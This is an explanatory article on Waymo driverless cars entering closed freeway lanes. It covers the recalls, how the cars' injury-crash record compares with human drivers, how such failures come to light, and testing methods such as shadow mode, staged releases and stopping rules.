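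The June recall covered only Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, but cars with both the fifth- and sixth-generation systems entered closed lanes in the autumn. The newer system has different sensors, so a recognition method that engineers tuned on the older cars might work less well on it. That would not explain why some fifth-generation cars entered closed lanes after receiving the remedy.

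The remedy may also have made entries less likely without eliminating them. As the fleet grew and drove more freeway miles, its cars would have encountered more closures. To test this explanation, an outsider would need to know how many closures the cars passed before and after June.

Alternatively, a later update may have weakened the remedy. News reports of the second recall mention no entries between 25 June and the end of September. At the autumn rate of eight in 37 days, there would likely have been about 21 in those 98 days. If there were none, something probably changed around the start of October, such as the software, the routes or the amount of night-time roadwork. But Waymo may have begun its count on 1 October.

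The evidence does not show which of these explanations is correct. Waymo began to resume freeway driving nine days after it started installing the new software, which suggests that it relied on a short check of the fix. Engineers may have tested the software for longer beforehand, but nine days is very little time to observe it on freeways with no one at the wheel.

The stated purpose of the 6 November update was to reduce exposure to closed lanes, which suggests that it was another attempt to keep cars away from the hazard rather than a change in how they recognised cones. Like the weather controls that Waymo first used against floods, such a measure fails when the company does not know about the hazard in time.

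### Fewer injury crashes than human drivers

Waymo calculates that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. Fortune reported the figure in November 2026, the same month as the freeway ban. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives the difference as 841 crashes.

By these numbers, human drivers would have had about 1,026 injury crashes over the same distance, while Waymo's cars had about 185. The analysis runs to the end of June, so it covers the period of the 13 spring entries. Even if all 13 had injured someone, Waymo's total would have been about 198 and the reduction would still have been 81%. Whether Waymo's cars enter closed lanes therefore has almost no effect on the crash figure.

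It also provides little evidence about freeways. Public freeway rides began only in November 2025, so most of the 270 million miles were probably on other roads.

The DMV was concerned about what could happen to road workers. A car that enters a work zone at highway speed could kill several people, and the lack of collisions so far does not make that unlikely in the long run. If the entries were independent, the zero-event bound for 24 entries without a collision would show only that the chance of a collision is probably below one in eight per entry. But seven of the entries happened on the same day, so they were not independent.

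Driverless cars can avoid many common human errors but still make errors that people seldom make. Replacing the human driver eliminates drunk driving and phone use at the wheel, which probably prevents a large number of injuries. But a Waymo can mistake a coned-off lane full of construction trucks for an open one, which most sober, attentive drivers would not do. A person can consistently think that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on average and that the DMV was right to keep them off freeways.

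In *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, Hughes (2026) objects to the comparison with human drivers because data on human crashes is easy to get, while data on automated vehicles is much harder to sort through. A fair comparison also has to include an estimate of minor human crashes that nobody reports. If that estimate is too high, it biases the comparison in Waymo's favor, and if it is too low, against Waymo.

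An independent study by IIHS reduces the concern that Waymo chose a flattering method. It found that Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, 68% below the human rate of 4.06, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 82% reduction Waymo reported, because the two analyses cover different miles and may count different kinds of crashes.

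However, the advantage varied greatly between cities. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but only 35% in San Francisco. Carscoops' headline *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as an exception. The overall result is still good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers.

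### How failures become known

False braking leaves different kinds of evidence than driving into a closed lane does. If a privately owned car brakes for a shadow, the owner may complain to NHTSA. Complaints can reveal a problem that causes no crashes, but how many people complain depends on publicity, as it did with Tesla. Someone who rides in a driverless taxi once may not know whether its braking was unusual.

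US companies must report certain crashes to NHTSA. A report on a Waymo freeway crash, reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), includes the time, weather, road type, driving system version and whether the car was within its operational design domain. Those details would have been very useful for the closed-lane entries. But the company itself submits the report, and a report alone does not establish who was at fault.

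Waymo said the closed-lane events behind the November recall caused no collisions, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), so crash reports would not include them. Crash reports also omit false braking unless it leads to a crash, which depends partly on whether another vehicle is close behind.

Telemetry, the data that cars send back to the company, can cover every mile. It is the best source for counting hard braking because the car measures its own deceleration. But someone still has to decide which braking was needless, and the company normally controls both the data and that decision.

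Telemetry is less reliable for finding recognition failures. If the software recognises cones but drives between them, engineers can search the logs for cars that passed through a line of cones. If it does not recognise the closure, the log may look like one from an ordinary drive in an open lane, and an automatic search would then miss the failure. Engineers can still find these cases by comparing the car's recorded position with a separate list of closures.

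Passengers' videos give the public evidence that the company does not control. Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that film of the Waymo at the police roadblock on Interstate 280 drew more than 3.3 million views. But a dramatic failure with a witness ready to film is more likely to be recorded and shared than a car slowing by 15 miles per hour on an empty road. View counts also measure public interest, not how often a failure happens. Slade's post drew attention to one ride in May, while Waymo's filing lists seven entries on a single day.

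Road crews and police are also often there to see a car enter an active work zone, and a patrol car chased Slade's. Regulators are therefore likely to learn about closed-lane entries sooner than about false braking, even if false braking is more common.

### Running new software in shadow mode

In shadow mode, new software runs on a car's computer and receives live sensor data but does not control the car. A human driver or the released software drives instead. The new software computes what it would do at each moment, and the car saves the sensor data when that differs enough from what the car does. Engineers then review these disagreements to find out which choice was better.

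Shadow mode is well suited to finding false braking. Suppose the new software would brake for the bridge's shadow, but the driver carries on. Two seconds later the car has crossed the dark band without hitting anything, so the engineers know there was no obstacle. Even if this happened only once per 100,000 miles, a fleet that covers 600,000 miles a day would record about six cases a day without endangering anyone behind.

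As in log replay, the new software's choices do not affect what happens next. Engineers therefore need to reset its plan regularly to match the car's actual position, or it would soon be planning for the wrong position.

Shadow mode can miss a closed-lane fault in a driverless fleet, where new software is compared with the released software. If both versions would enter the lane, the comparison shows no disagreement and doesn't trigger the car to save the data. A human driver would normally stay out of the lane, so new software that chose to enter would produce a clear disagreement.

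Suppose the old and new versions of the software would each enter one closure in 100. If their errors are independent, their decisions differ at about 2% of closures, which gives engineers many cases to review. If both versions fail at the same closures, their decisions never differ, although each still fails at 1% of closures. Shared errors are likely because new software usually shares much of its training data and design with the version it replaces.

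The priority fault is even harder to find this way. A car may have to choose between a closed lane's cones and the traffic only because it waited too long to merge. If the driver merges early, the new software never faces that choice, even if it would have waited too long itself. Engineers need a simulator or a car under the new software's control to test the whole sequence.

### Staged release and stopping rules

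In a staged release, the company gives new software to a few cars first and adds more in steps. A stopping rule, written in advance, defines which results will halt the release or return the cars to the old version. The new software controls the cars, so engineers can observe the consequences of its choices, but only a small part of the fleet is at risk.

Suppose the old software brakes falsely once per 10,000 miles and a new version does so once per 2,000 miles. The company installs the new version in 40 cars, which each drive 150 miles a day for a week, or 42,000 miles in total. The flawed version will brake falsely 21 times on average, while a version as good as the old one would do so about four times. If the company stops the release after ten false brakings, it has a 99.7% chance of stopping the flawed version and about a 1% chance of stopping a good one.

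The same stage would probably miss a rare closed-lane fault. If the new version enters a closed lane once per million miles, there is only about a 4% chance that any of the 40 cars will do so that week. Smaller early stages would protect more people but make the fault even less likely to appear.

Counting closures is more informative than counting miles. Waymo could send cars with specialists at the wheel past known closures at night, in different cities and with traffic alongside. If the software handled 200 independent closures without trying to enter one, its failure rate would probably be below 1.5% per closure. That limit is still high for a work zone with people on foot, so Waymo would need to test thousands of closures or add strong evidence from simulation. Repeated passes of the same closure would provide much less evidence.

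The stopping rule should also depend on the possible harm. Ten cases of mild braking may be acceptable, but a single entry into an active work zone is a good reason to halt driverless freeway service until engineers understand why it happened. This rule would have stopped the service after the first of the autumn entries and prevented the later ones. The drawback is that cars would have to make longer trips on city streets, which have their own risks.

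Waymo could also apply a stopping rule to a specific stretch of road, immediately routing every other car away from it once one car enters a closed lane there. Waymo has not published the times and exact locations of the seven entries on 18 May, so it is unclear how many this rule would have prevented. If all seven cars entered the same closure one after another, it might have prevented up to six of the entries.

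Both rules require someone to notice the first entry, which is hard if the car has not recognised the closure. Scott Moura, a transport researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told ABC7 that agencies doing roadworks already feed data into exchanges that connect to vehicles. Waymo could compare each car's position with those closures within seconds and notify its staff of a match, even without an alert from the car's sensors. This would miss closures that a crew sets up early or moves without updating the data.
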